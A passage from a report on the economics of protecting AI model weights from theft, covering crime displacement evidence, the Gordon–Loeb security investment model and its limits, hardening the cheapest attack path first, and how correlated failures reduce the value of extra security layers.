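The displacement rate for chip and PIN depends heavily on when one calculates it. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* compares the first halves of 2004 and 2005. Card-not-present losses rose by £20.4 million, while all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Even if chip and PIN caused the entire rise, the shift to remote purchases offset only about 38% of the fall in other fraud.

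The result is very different when the comparison runs to 2007. Total losses were about £504 million in 2004, and ITPro's *Card fraud abroad up claims APACS* gives £535.2 million for 2007. Over that period, fraud in British shops fell by £146 million but all other card fraud rose by about £177 million, which implies a displacement rate of roughly 120%.

That figure overstates switching, because remote fraud would have grown anyway. Many more people were shopping online, as APACS pointed out in Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*. Comparing fraud with spending is fairer. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that fraud took 0.14% of card spending in 2004 and 0.12% in 2008, when losses reached £609.9 million. At the 2004 rate, losses in 2008 would have been about £710 million. The published percentages are rounded, so the saving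 could be between about £50 million and £160 million, and other changes may have contributed. Still, the saving suggests that displacement was large but incomplete.

Card fraud fell to £440.3 million in 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. APACS had predicted that fraud abroad would come under control as other European countries switched to chips, closing the path criminals had used since Britain's own switch.

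Remote purchase fraud has remained a problem, accounting for £423.5 million of losses in 2025 across a record 3.2 million cases, an average of about £130 each. The consumer organisation Which? says that extra checks such as one-time passcodes deterred online card fraud only briefly. Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* describes one way criminals get round these checks, which is to trick customers into revealing the passcode and use it to add the card to a digital wallet.

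Some criminals persuade customers to make the payment themselves, so there is no technical barrier left to defeat. Computer Weekly reports that losses from this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, while losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by 5%, to £703.4 million. Criminals switching from one to the other could account for less than half of the rise, because the rise was about £92 million and the fall was only about £37 million.

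### Burglary and street crime

Ordinary crime shows less displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, street lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%.

The 26% figure shows how often researchers found any displacement, not how much crime moved. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could estimate the overall effect after allowing for crime that moved to nearby areas. When crime moved, the increase nearby was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measure was still worth having.

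A later review of 65 studies by Braga and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about extra policing on the few streets where crime is most concentrated. It found that the surrounding streets were more likely to share the benefit than to receive displaced crime. One plausible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols end.

These reviews probably underestimate displacement somewhat. An evaluator who compares burglaries on two neighbouring estates will not notice a burglar who has taken up card fraud or moved to another city. More importantly for AI labs, much street crime is opportunistic. Someone who would take an unlocked bicycle may go home if it is locked, but a spy with orders to obtain a particular file will look for another way to get it.

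### Break-ins to company networks

For computer intrusion, most of the published evidence consists of annual reports from companies that investigate break-ins. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes one called *M-Trends*. It gives the most common ways in as percentages of the intrusions for which investigators could identify one:

| Year of intrusion | Software flaws | Phishing e-mails | Stolen passwords and other credentials |
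|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| 2023 | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| 2024 | 33% | 14% | 16% |

Phishing e-mails, which trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, declined in both years. The use of software flaws rose and then fell, while the use of stolen credentials fell and then rose. Attackers may have given up on phishing as e-mail filters improved, and then switched from software flaws to stolen credentials.

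In the telecoms company Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 14% in the 2024 edition to 20% in the 2025 edition. In Mandiant's data, the share fell over a largely overlapping period. The two companies see different victims, and a change in who asks for help can alter the percentages even if no attacker changes method. A single campaign can have the same effect. Much of an earlier increase, in Verizon's 2024 edition, came from one criminal group's use of a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

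A more basic problem with percentages is that they must add up to 100. Suppose 22 of 100 intrusions begin with phishing and 32 with software flaws. Better e-mail filters then stop 12 of the phishing attacks, and those attackers give up. The 32 intrusions that used software flaws now make up 36% of the remaining 88, a rise of four percentage points, even though no attacker switched methods.

Business products, such as security and networking equipment, made up a larger share of the zero-days Google counted in 2024 than in 2023, mainly because zero-days in other products fell more. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Google's total fell from 98 to 75, and the number in business products fell from 36 to 33, so their share rose from 37% to 44%. That rise doesn't by itself show that attackers switched to business products from phones and web browsers,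 where their use of zero-days fell by about half and about a third, respectively.

Some attackers may still have switched, since the number of zero-days in business products might have fallen further without better defences on phones and browsers. The counts also include only detected zero-days. To establish substitution, researchers would need to follow the same attackers before and after a control is introduced, or compare similar companies that adopted it at different times. The evidence on overseas use of copied British cards comes closer to that standard than any of the intrusion reports.

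### Who moves and who gives up

Displacement rates vary widely across these cases, mostly depending on whether the people who used the old path still find the next one worthwhile. Suppose ten gangs would each attack the developer's weights by path A for $1 million, and the developer then makes path A more expensive than all the others. A gang will move to path B only if it has the skills to use B and expects to gain more than the $3 million B costs. If four of the ten meet both conditions, the displacement rate is 40%.

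Whether attackers switch therefore depends heavily on the cost gap between the paths. If path B cost $1.1 million, most of the gangs with the right skills would probably move. Card criminals faced a gap of this kind in 2005, because a copied stripe that no longer worked in a British shop still worked in a foreign cash machine.

Differences in skill can make the gap wider for one attacker than for another. A gang that knows how to copy cards can keep copying them for use abroad, but it may not know how to bribe a lab employee. Allodi and Massacci found that criminals kept using the same software exploit for about two years, which suggests that even skilled attackers move slowly when the next path requires new tools. When they do, a short evaluation will underestimate displacement.

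An attacker's commitment to the target determines how large a gap they will accept between the closed path and the alternative. A hijacker who wanted to leave the country could try another way out or stay home, and a burglar can rob a different house. A terrorist group that wanted hostages and publicity could get both from a kidnapping.

A state that wants one particular lab's weights will switch paths even if the difference in cost is much larger. The $2 million between paths A and B is small compared with its budget, and it probably has the skills for more than one path. Against such an attacker, the lab should assume a displacement rate close to 100% and value a control by how much it adds to the cost of the theft.

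## How the return on security spending falls

The developer still has $20 million to spend, and how much security each dollar buys depends on where the earlier dollars went. The standard economic model of security spending leaves this out because it assumes the attacker never switches paths. The model is still the usual starting point for deciding how much to spend.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. The probability of an attack is t, a successful attack costs the firm λ dollars, and their product is L. If the firm spends nothing more on security, an attack succeeds with probability v, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an additional z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), the breach function.

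They make three assumptions about this function. Information that is perfectly safe stays safe. A firm that spends nothing stays as vulnerable as it was. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and the chance approaches zero without reaching it.

That third assumption is diminishing returns. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, justifies it by arguing that sensible managers buy the most productive measures first. In its example, an invented maker of household appliances has a database worth $100 million with an 80% chance of a breach. By the guide's formula, the first $1 million of extra security cuts the expected loss by $70 million, the second by about $7 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $0.6 million. The company should stop after the third because the fourth saves less than it costs.

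More generally, the firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and it is largest at the spending level z* where

−S′(z*, v) × L = 1

Here S′ is the rate at which the chance of a breach changes with spending. The left-hand side is what the next dollar saves, so the firm should keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar.

To get numbers out of this, Gordon and Loeb chose two families of breach function, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

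- Class I: S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- Class II: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

For a Class I firm with L = $400,000, v = 1, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first dollar of security spending saves $4. Once the firm has spent $100,000, the chance that an attack succeeds has halved and the next dollar saves $1, so it should stop there, having spent 25% of its initial expected loss.

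Class II behaves differently when information is very vulnerable. With the same α, the first $100,000 squares the chance that an attack succeeds. This cuts a 30% chance to 9%, but a 95% chance only to about 90%. With L still at $400,000, the firm should spend only on information whose vulnerability lies between roughly 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb's example of information too vulnerable to be worth protecting is a firm's plan to sell a division, which so many people know about that watching them all would cost too much.

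### Where the 37% comes from

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

An even simpler breach function shows where this number comes from. Suppose each dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by the same small proportion, and let x be the number of dollars that the first dollar saves. The best level of spending, as a share of the expected loss, is then

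ln(x) / x

which reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e. If the first dollar saves far more than $2.72, security is so productive that a small budget removes most of the risk. If it saves less, the firm soon reaches the point where another dollar saves less than a dollar.

Their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) turned this into advice for managers in *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security*, which described spending above 37% as "generally uneconomical". But Gordon and Loeb had proved the limit only for particular forms of function and left open whether it held for every function that met their assumptions.

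It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered threats that a firm can remove completely by spending a finite sum b:

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 from b onwards

When k is just above 2, a firm may need to spend almost 50% of its expected loss. Willemson then showed how to adjust the end of the curve so that it meets all the original assumptions. If one technical condition on the curve's smoothness is dropped, k can approach 1 and the best level of spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. The chance of a breach then falls in nearly a straight line, so the last dollars reduce it almost as much as the first.

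The mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov found that the 37% limit holds if the breach function is log-convex, as Ebel and Mitra (2023) explain in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*. This means that the percentage by which each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk never rises. In Willemson's examples, that percentage rises steeply as spending approaches b.

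Hausken, whom Willemson credits with the first counterexamples, also questioned the assumption of diminishing returns. He compared returns that fall throughout, rise and then fall, rise throughout, or stay constant, and the 37% limit can fail in all four cases. When returns rise and then fall, a firm should spend nothing on information with low vulnerability, then jump to a substantial budget once the vulnerability passes a certain point. When returns rise throughout or stay constant, it should spend either nothing or the maximum. Rising returns are plausible in practice, since an alarm system does little good until the company also pays someone to respond to it.

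Hardly anyone has measured which shape is right. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson discusses a Japanese study of e-mail viruses by Tanaka and Matsuura, which found that Class II fitted better than Class I. The study compared only those two, so another function might have fitted better still. Willemson also points out that Gordon and Loeb's assumptions allow absurd cases, in which the more vulnerable of two systems becomes the safer one after the same spending on each. The 37% limit therefore applies to certain curves, and a manager would need evidence that the firm's returns follow such a curve before relying on the limit.

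### An attacker who tries harder

The Gordon–Loeb model has two larger gaps for an AI developer. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so their model may not cover the theft of a leading AI model's weights. They also assume a single threat with a fixed probability. In their model, better security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make the attacker give up or look for another way in.

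Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who responds. The defender spends first, then the attacker sees the result and decides how many times to try, given that each attempt costs money and succeeds with probability s. In one example, a break-in gains the attacker 10 units of money and costs the defender 10, and each attempt costs the attacker 1.

With no extra security, s is 75% and the attacker does best by making about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions), which gives a 93% chance of getting in. If the defender spends 2.15 units, s falls to 24%, but the attacker now makes about 3.7 attempts and still has a 63% chance of getting in. The attacker stops trying only when the defender has spent 6.88 units and s is below 10%. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the "price of deterrence".

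In this example the defender does best to pay it, which means spending about 69% of the potential loss. The Gordon–Loeb formula for the same breach function gives an optimal spend of only 1.74 units. With other numbers, the best choice can be to spend an intermediate amount or nothing, and a small change in the system's initial vulnerability can change which choice is best. A defender may even have reason to spend close to the full potential loss.

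The attacker Ebel and Mitra describe can choose how hard to try but has only one way in. The developer with four paths faces an attacker who can also choose which path to attack. That choice is enough to make returns fall, even if each dollar of hardening works as well as the one before.

### Raising the cheapest path

Paths A, B, C and D would cost the attacker $1 million, $3 million, $6 million and $10 million, and each dollar of hardening adds one dollar to the cost of the path it is spent on. The developer should start with path A, the cheapest. The first $2 million brings A up to $3 million, level with B, and each of those dollars raises the attacker's minimum cost by a dollar.

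After that, a dollar spent on A alone doesn't make theft more expensive, because the thief would use B. The developer has to raise the cost of both, so each dollar adds only 50 cents to the cost of theft. When A and B each reach $6 million, C is tied with them and each dollar adds 33 cents. With k paths tied for cheapest, a dollar adds 1/k dollars.

No other plan does better. To make theft cost K, the developer has to bring every path cheaper than K up to K, and anything spent beyond that is wasted. If K₁ to Kₙ are the original costs of the paths, the smallest budget that achieves K is

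B(K) = max(0, K − K₁) + max(0, K − K₂) + … + max(0, K − Kₙ)

For the four paths, in millions of dollars, this gives:

| Budget | Spent on A | Spent on B | Spent on C | Spent on D | Cost of theft | The next dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | $0.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | $0.33 |
| 20 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 10 | $0.25 |

The developer's $20 million can therefore raise the cost of theft from $1 million to $10 million. If the developer spends it all on path A, theft costs only $3 million, the cost of using path B, and $18 million is wasted. Splitting the money equally, with $5 million for each path, raises the cost of theft to $6 million, which the developer could have achieved with $8 million.

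The average return on the $20 million is 45 cents per dollar, but the next dollar adds only 25 cents. The marginal return stays at 25 cents no matter how much more the developer spends, because all four paths are already tied and there is no fifth. For a developer with 20 paths at similar prices, it would fall to five cents.

These figures assume that the developer knows what each path costs and has no control that covers several paths at once.

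Hardening is also easier on some paths than on others. Let hᵢ be the amount that each dollar adds to the cost of path i. Raising that path by one dollar then takes 1/hᵢ dollars, and raising all the tied paths by one dollar takes the sum of these amounts. Each dollar of the budget therefore adds

1 / (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/hₖ)

to the cost of theft, where the sum covers the k tied paths.

The path that is hardest to improve contributes the most to this sum. If all four paths are tied and a dollar spent on D adds only ten cents to the cost of using that path, while a dollar spent on any of the others still adds a full dollar, raising all four by one dollar takes $1 + $1 + $1 + $10 = $13. Each dollar then adds less than eight cents to the cost of theft, and about 77% of the budget goes to D. If the developer can instead harden A ten times as efficiently as before, while a dollar spent on B, C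 or D still adds a dollar, the return rises only from 25 cents to 32.

When an attacker can pick any path, the developer should make the cheap paths equally expensive to attack, even if that means spending most of the money on the least productive measures. This conflicts with the advice to buy the most productive measures first, which makes sense when each measure reduces risk independently.

### From a higher price to a smaller loss

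Making model weights more expensive to steal benefits the developer only when an attacker decides that they aren't worth the price.

Three attackers might want the weights, and they are willing to spend up to $2 million, $5 million and $12 million. Each gives up once theft costs that much. The formula for B(K) gives the budgets that achieve this:

| Attacker will spend up to | Gives up when the developer has spent |
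|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 million |
| $5 million | $6 million |
| $12 million | $28 million |

Between these points, additional spending makes theft more expensive but doesn't prevent any. A developer that has spent $15 million is no safer against these three attackers than one that has spent $6 million.

The developer also needs to know how much a theft would cost it before it can decide where to stop spending. Suppose the loss would be $60 million, exactly one of the three attackers will come, each is equally likely, and an attacker who can afford the theft always succeeds. Deterring any one of them then cuts the expected loss by $20 million. Deterring the first costs $1 million and the second another $5 million, so both are worth it. Deterring the third would cost another $22 million, which is more than it saves. The developer should spend $6 million, or 10% of the $60 million it would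 otherwise expect to lose.

If the loss is $69 million, each attacker who gives up saves $23 million, so the last $22 million is barely worth spending. The best budget then jumps from $6 million to $28 million, about 41% of the expected loss and above Gordon and Loeb's limit.

With only one possible attacker, the best level of spending can exceed the limit by much more. Suppose the attacker willing to spend $12 million is certain to come. If a theft would cost the developer $29 million, the developer should spend $28 million, or 97% of its expected loss. If a theft would cost $27 million, the developer should spend nothing.

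### Many attackers

A real developer won't know exactly what each attacker is willing to spend, and there may be many attackers, which smooths out the steps. If a large number of potential attackers have spending limits spread evenly between $1 million and $11 million, each extra $1 million added to the cost of theft makes another 10% of the attackers give up.

The developer's first $2 million of spending raises the cost of theft to $3 million and deters 20% of the attackers. A budget of $8 million deters half of them, $20 million deters 90%, and $24 million deters all of them. Each additional $1 million deters 10% of the attackers at first, then 5%, then 3.3%, and finally 2.5%. Every increase in spending up to $24 million therefore deters some attackers, but the number deterred per dollar falls at the same budget levels as the marginal return on the cost of theft.

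Partial defence can be worthwhile even when every attacker finds and uses the cheapest path. In this example, a developer that spends $2 million on path A deters a fifth of its potential attackers, even though the other three paths are unchanged. The same $2 million spent on path D would deter nobody, so partial defence is worthless here only if the money goes to the wrong path. Herley also disputed the claim that partial defence is worthless, but on the grounds that few people face a determined attacker.

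The smoothing depends on how widely the attackers' limits vary. In general, the saving from the next dollar equals the loss from a theft times the share of attackers who would give up if theft cost one dollar more, divided by the number of tied paths. If many attackers have similar limits, that share can rise faster than the number of tied paths, in which case the return on security spending rises for a while before it falls.

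The return on security spending can also fall to almost nothing over a wide range of budgets. RAND's top two tiers of attacker have budgets of up to $10 million and up to $1 billion. In the four-path example, the developer can deter an attacker who will spend $10 million with a budget of $20 million. Deterring one who will spend $1 billion would take nearly $4 billion, because the developer would have to raise the cost of attack on all four paths to $1 billion. If no attacker had a limit between $10 million and $1 billion, spending beyond the first $20 million would deter no additional attackers until the total reached nearly $4 billion.

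### The same rule in other settings

Political scientists and engineers have reached the same plan. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, models a government protecting several sites from terrorists who can see how well it defends each one. The sites differ in value, so the terrorists compare what they can expect to gain from each. The government should first protect the site that offers them most, until it is no more attractive than the next, and then protect both together. In Powell's model, defences make an attack less likely to succeed rather than more expensive, but the order of spending is the same because the attacker again picks the best remaining option.

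Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, prove a similar rule for a "series system", one that fails if any of its components fails. Each attack on a component has a cost and a chance of success. The attacker starts with the component that is cheapest to attack relative to the chance of success and, if that attack fails, moves on to the next. To make this campaign as expensive as possible, the defender protects the most attractive component until it is only as attractive as the second, then protects both until they are only as attractive as the third, and so on.

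Their rule becomes the one for the four paths if every attack is certain to succeed, because the attacker then pays for only one. When attacks can fail, spreading the defender's money across components is less wasteful. Suppose two components each cost $10 to attack, and each attack has a 50% chance of success. The attacker expects to pay $15, which is $10 for the first attempt plus a 50% chance of paying another $10 if it fails. If the defender spends $1 on each component, raising the cost of each attack to $11, the attacker's expected cost rises to $16.50. Each dollar of defense adds 75 cents to that cost, compared with 50 cents if the first attack always worked.

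For the same reason, their defender can't always ignore the less attractive components. If one of them is very cheap to strengthen, the defender may need to spend on it first, because the attacker may reach it later in the campaign. Azaiez and Bier note that if the attacker can make only one attempt to bring down the system, it may be pointless to protect any but the most attractive components, however cheap the others are to improve. A thief who needs only one path to the weights and is sure to succeed on it is in a similar position to that attacker.

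They also study a "parallel system", which keeps working until all its components fail. An attacker has to defeat every component, as with the layers on a single path. For this system they advise strengthening the strongest layer first, because if one layer is likely to prove unbeatable, the attacker would rather find out before spending money on the others.

For example, suppose two layers each cost $1 million to attack, and one stops 80% of attempts while the other stops 20%. An attacker who starts with the strong layer pays $1.2 million on average, because only one attempt in five reaches the weak layer. Starting with the weak layer would cost $1.8 million on average, so the attacker starts with the strong one. Making the strong layer $1 more expensive to attack then adds $1 to the attacker's average cost, while the same increase on the weak layer adds only 20 cents. This holds until the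 strong layer becomes so expensive to attack that starting with the weak layer costs less.

### A correction

Azaiez and Bier extended these results to systems that mix series and parallel parts at any depth, but part of that extension is wrong. They took the attacker's strategy from the engineering problem of finding the cheapest order in which to test a machine's components to learn whether the machine works. Their method finds the best order within each group of components, then treats the group as a single component and repeats. A tester who follows it always finishes one group before starting another.

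*Sequential Testing of Series-Parallel Systems of Small Depth* (Boros and Unluyurt, 1999) gave examples in which a testing rule from the literature, and some improved versions of it, did not find the cheapest order of tests. *A note on "optimal resource allocation for security in reliability systems"* (Ünlüyurt and Boros, 2009) showed that the testing results for mixed systems in Azaiez and Bier's 2007 journal paper were incorrect.

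In *Sequential Testing of Series Parallel Systems*, Işık (2013) explains that the group-by-group method finds the cheapest testing order for systems with one or two levels of grouping but can fail at three. In an example with five components that each cost one unit to test, the method's order costs 3.035 units on average, while sometimes leaving a group half finished can lower the average to 2.993. The gap is tiny here, but Işık cites other cases in which it can be arbitrarily large.

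The error is dangerous for a defender because an attacker who finds a better order than the one the method gives will pay less than the defender calculated. The rules for pure series and pure parallel systems don't depend on the faulty result, so they still hold. The error also doesn't affect the thief's problem as long as the paths share no steps, because that problem has only two levels, a choice of paths and a chain of steps along each.

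### Fixed costs and weaker hardening

So far every dollar, starting with the first, has bought the same amount of hardening. But many controls have a large fixed cost. If path B runs through an old system, the developer may have to replace that system before it can make B any harder to attack.

If that replacement costs $5 million and everything else stays the same, the first $2 million still raises the cost of theft to $3 million. The next $5 million pays for the replacement and doesn't raise the cost of theft. After that, each dollar adds 50 cents again until theft costs $6 million, which takes $13 million in total. Making theft cost $10 million takes $25 million in total.

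A developer that stopped as soon as spending had no effect would stop at $2 million, which could be a serious mistake. But if it has only $6 million in total, it should stop there, because it can't afford to finish the replacement and start hardening. Gordon and Loeb similarly conclude that, in their model, a fixed cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm should spend, unless the cost is so large that the firm should spend nothing.

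A developer can also make a fixed payment to remove a path altogether, for example by ending a contractor's access to the weights. Removing a path is worth more the higher the developer wants to raise the cost of theft. If the target is $3 million, closing path A is worth at most $2 million, which is what hardening A to that level would cost. If the target is $10 million, closing A is worth up to $9 million. Once A is closed, only three paths need hardening, so each further dollar of spending raises the cost of theft by 33 cents instead of 25.

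Each additional hardening measure can also add less protection than the one before. For example, the first guard on a door makes a bigger difference than the tenth. Azaiez and Bier assumed constant returns; they considered diminishing returns more realistic but left them for later work.

Suppose the cost of raising the price of any of the four paths grows with the square of the increase, so that adding $1 million costs $1 million, adding $2 million costs $4 million, and adding $3 million costs $9 million. The developer should still raise the cheapest path first and then keep the tied paths level, since a thief will take any path left below the others. But returns now fall both because the developer has to spread its money over more paths and because each further increase in a path's price costs more than the last.

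With $20 million, it can spend $16 million on path A and $4 million on path B, which raises the cost of theft by either path to $5 million. That is half of what the same budget achieved when hardening kept its full effect, and the next dollar spent raises the cost of theft by only about eight cents. Raising that cost to $10 million would now take $146 million instead of $20 million.

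## When another layer helps, and when it adds nothing

So far, this report has treated hardening a path as adding a sum of money to its cost. In practice, a developer adds layers, such as a second login check or a guard at the door. The value of a new layer depends on the ones already there and on whether a single event could defeat all of them.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose the layers on one path are independent, so getting past one doesn't change a thief's odds against the next. If the thief gets past each layer with probability p, the probability of getting past all n is pⁿ. When p is 10%, two layers let through 1% of attempts and four let through 0.01%. Under these assumptions, a developer could make theft on that path as unlikely as it liked by adding layers.

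Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that defeats every layer together. For example, the thief might steal the password of an administrator who runs all of them. If b is the probability of such a failure, the chance of getting past n layers is

b + (1 − b)pⁿ

| Layers | Chance of getting through if independent | Chance with a 2% common-cause failure |
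|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The second layer lowers the thief's chance of success by almost nine percentage points, the third by 0.9 and the fourth by less than 0.1. Even a hundred layers would not bring it below b, which is 2%. With three layers in place, halving b to 1% lowers the thief's chance about 11 times as much as adding a fourth layer.

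The difference is even larger for a thief who can keep trying. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000 and has the same chance of success. With four independent layers, a theft would take 10,000 attempts on average and cost $100 million. With the common-cause failure, it would take about 50 attempts and cost $500,000. The minimum number of layers that RAND sets for its higher security levels therefore gives much less protection if the layers share a weakness.

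Layers can share a supplier, whose tampered update reaches all of them, or a piece of software with one flaw. They can also share an administrator or a set of credentials, like the forged badge that opened both the turnstile and the office door. Some links are harder to see, and *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes experiments in which programs written by different teams for the same job had strongly correlated failures. If the failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million. Using several versions still helped, but far less than independence would imply.

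Whether layers fail together also depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites by name and back each other up. If each server has a separate password that an attacker must guess, breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If they all run software with the same defect, it takes hardly more work than breaking into one. Placing the servers on different continents prevents one fire from destroying them all but doesn't remove the defect.

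### Choosing layers that differ

Engineers try to prevent common-cause failures through diversity, or deliberately making the layers different. The mildest form is separation, such as using different teams, buildings or power supplies for each layer. Littlewood and Strigini argue that separation can at best make the layers fail independently, and rarely does, because some influence always reaches both. A stronger form uses layers that work in different ways. In the strongest form, engineers choose each layer to stop what the others tend to miss, so the layers can fail together less often than independent layers would.

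They show why with two systems, A and B, that watch a network for intruders. If Q is the share of attacks each one misses on average, then

chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when B tends to catch the attacks that A misses.

As an invented example, suppose there are two equally common types of attack and three detectors on the market.

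| Detector | Misses of type 1 | Misses of type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| B | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| C | 45% | 5% | 25% |

A buyer who looks only at the averages will choose A and B, because C has the worst average of the three. If misses are independent within each attack type, A and B together miss 6.25% of attacks, while A and C together miss 2%.

The gap widens when the attacker can choose the type of attack. Against A and B, the attacker would use type 2 and get past both 12.25% of the time. Against A and C, neither type works more than 2.25% of the time.

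Even if misses are not independent within each type of attack, a pair of detectors can never miss more attacks of a given type than its better member does. A and C therefore miss at most 5% of attacks. For A and B the limit is 20%, so the second detector might add nothing. To calculate these figures, a buyer needs detection rates for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that most published tests gave only an average.

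*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for protecting AI models against the most capable states. It calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between a lab's secure sites. A spy who has tampered with one supplier's product would still have to defeat the other. The draft leaves open whether several such devices in a row would be enough against a state.

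Diversity helps only if the thief has to defeat all the parts. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2021), in *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security*, modelled additions to computer-controlled systems such as cars. An extra safeguard lowered the expected loss as long as losing the safeguard itself did little harm. A second sensor could also lower it if the system checked one sensor against the other, so that an attacker had to fool both. A second cloud provider with its own copy of a lab's weights gives no such protection, because a thief needs only one copy.

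### Air marshals, armed pilots and a second barrier

Analysts rarely estimate the value of one security layer given all the others. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, did so for three measures against a repeat of the September 11 attacks. The first was a secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew fixes across the aisle before opening the cockpit door in flight. The second was air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, and the third was a programme that lets pilots volunteer to carry guns.

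One analysis of airline security estimates that each of 11 existing measures before boarding, such as watch lists and checkpoint searches, has a 10% chance of stopping a plot. Its estimates for the existing layers on board are 5% for passengers, 10% for the crew, 1% for other police officers who happen to be aboard and 75% for the reinforced cockpit door. If all these layers work independently, 6.6% of plots get past every one, so together they stop about 93%.

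A new layer can only stop the 6.6% of hijacking attempts that the existing layers miss. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a secondary barrier would stop 75% of the hijackers who reached it, which would add about five percentage points to the 93% already stopped. They expected marshals and armed pilots to succeed almost every time they were present, but they expected marshals on only 10% of the relevant flights and armed pilots on 25%.

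They then calculated how frequent attacks would have to be for each measure to pay for itself:

break-even attacks per year = annual cost ÷ (loss from a successful attack × added chance of stopping it)

With a loss of $50 billion, their results were as follows.

| Measure | Annual cost | Added chance of stopping an attack | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | one attack in 200 years |
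| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | one attack in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 attacks a year |

Stewart and Mueller rounded up the marshals' gain, which is about 0.66 points. Without the rounding, marshals need about 3.6 attacks a year to break even. The calculation works only if these are attacks that would succeed with no security at all. The other layers would stop most of them, so the marshals would be worth their cost if roughly one attack still succeeded every four years. That is far more than the United States has experienced.

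Stewart and Mueller also tried a cheaper mixture, with barriers on every aircraft, twice the budget for armed pilots and a quarter of the budget for marshals. It added 5.8 points for $357.5 million a year. Keeping all the marshals would have cost another $900 million and raised the gain to only 5.9 points. On top of the barriers and the extra armed pilots, the entire marshal programme adds about 0.08 points, an eighth of what it adds without them. It adds less because far fewer hijackers would get far enough to meet a marshal, though the marshals are as effective as before.

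The percentages are mostly judgements, and changing them changes the results. If checkpoint staff caught half of all hijackers instead of a tenth, the barrier would add three percentage points instead of five. Stewart and Mueller deliberately chose low figures for the existing layers, which makes all three new layers look more effective, but the marshals still performed poorly.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, as the published analysis acknowledges. RTCA, an aviation standards body, had found that a trained team might take over a cockpit within seconds while the door was open. An open door is a common-cause failure because it makes the reinforced door useless and also leaves passengers and marshals almost no time to react. If hijackers always waited for that moment, and the remaining layers worked as assumed, about 27% of plots would succeed without a secondary barrier. The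 barrier would then lower that share by about 20 percentage points, four times the published estimate, because it still works when the reinforced door, passengers and marshals are least effective.

### One control on several paths

A secondary cockpit barrier can help stop a hijacking, but it does not stop a bomb in a suitcase. Good intelligence on a terrorist group might stop either plot, which makes it a shared control.

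The developer's four paths, A to D, cost an attacker $1 million, $3 million, $6 million and $10 million. Suppose one control adds $4 million to the cost of A, B and C but doesn't affect D. If the developer installs it first, those three paths cost $5 million, $7 million and $10 million, so theft costs $5 million. Hardening the paths separately to the same level would take $4 million on A and $2 million on B, so the control is worth $6 million at the start.

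If the developer has already spent $8 million bringing A and B up to C's $6 million, the same control raises all three from $6 million to $10 million. Hardening them separately would cost $4 million each, so the control is now worth $12 million.

The shared control gains value as the developer spends more. At first, much of its effect falls on paths the thief wouldn't have used anyway, but making paths B and C harder to attack starts to matter once they become as attractive as A. Hardening each path separately also becomes less productive as more paths tie for easiest, which makes the shared control better by comparison.

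The extra strength on B and C isn't wasted if the developer buys the control first and continues spending later. What counts is how expensive it eventually wants to make theft:

| Target cost of theft | Separate hardening only | Hardening still needed with the shared control | Value of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $2 million | none | $2 million |
| $5 million | $6 million | none | $6 million |
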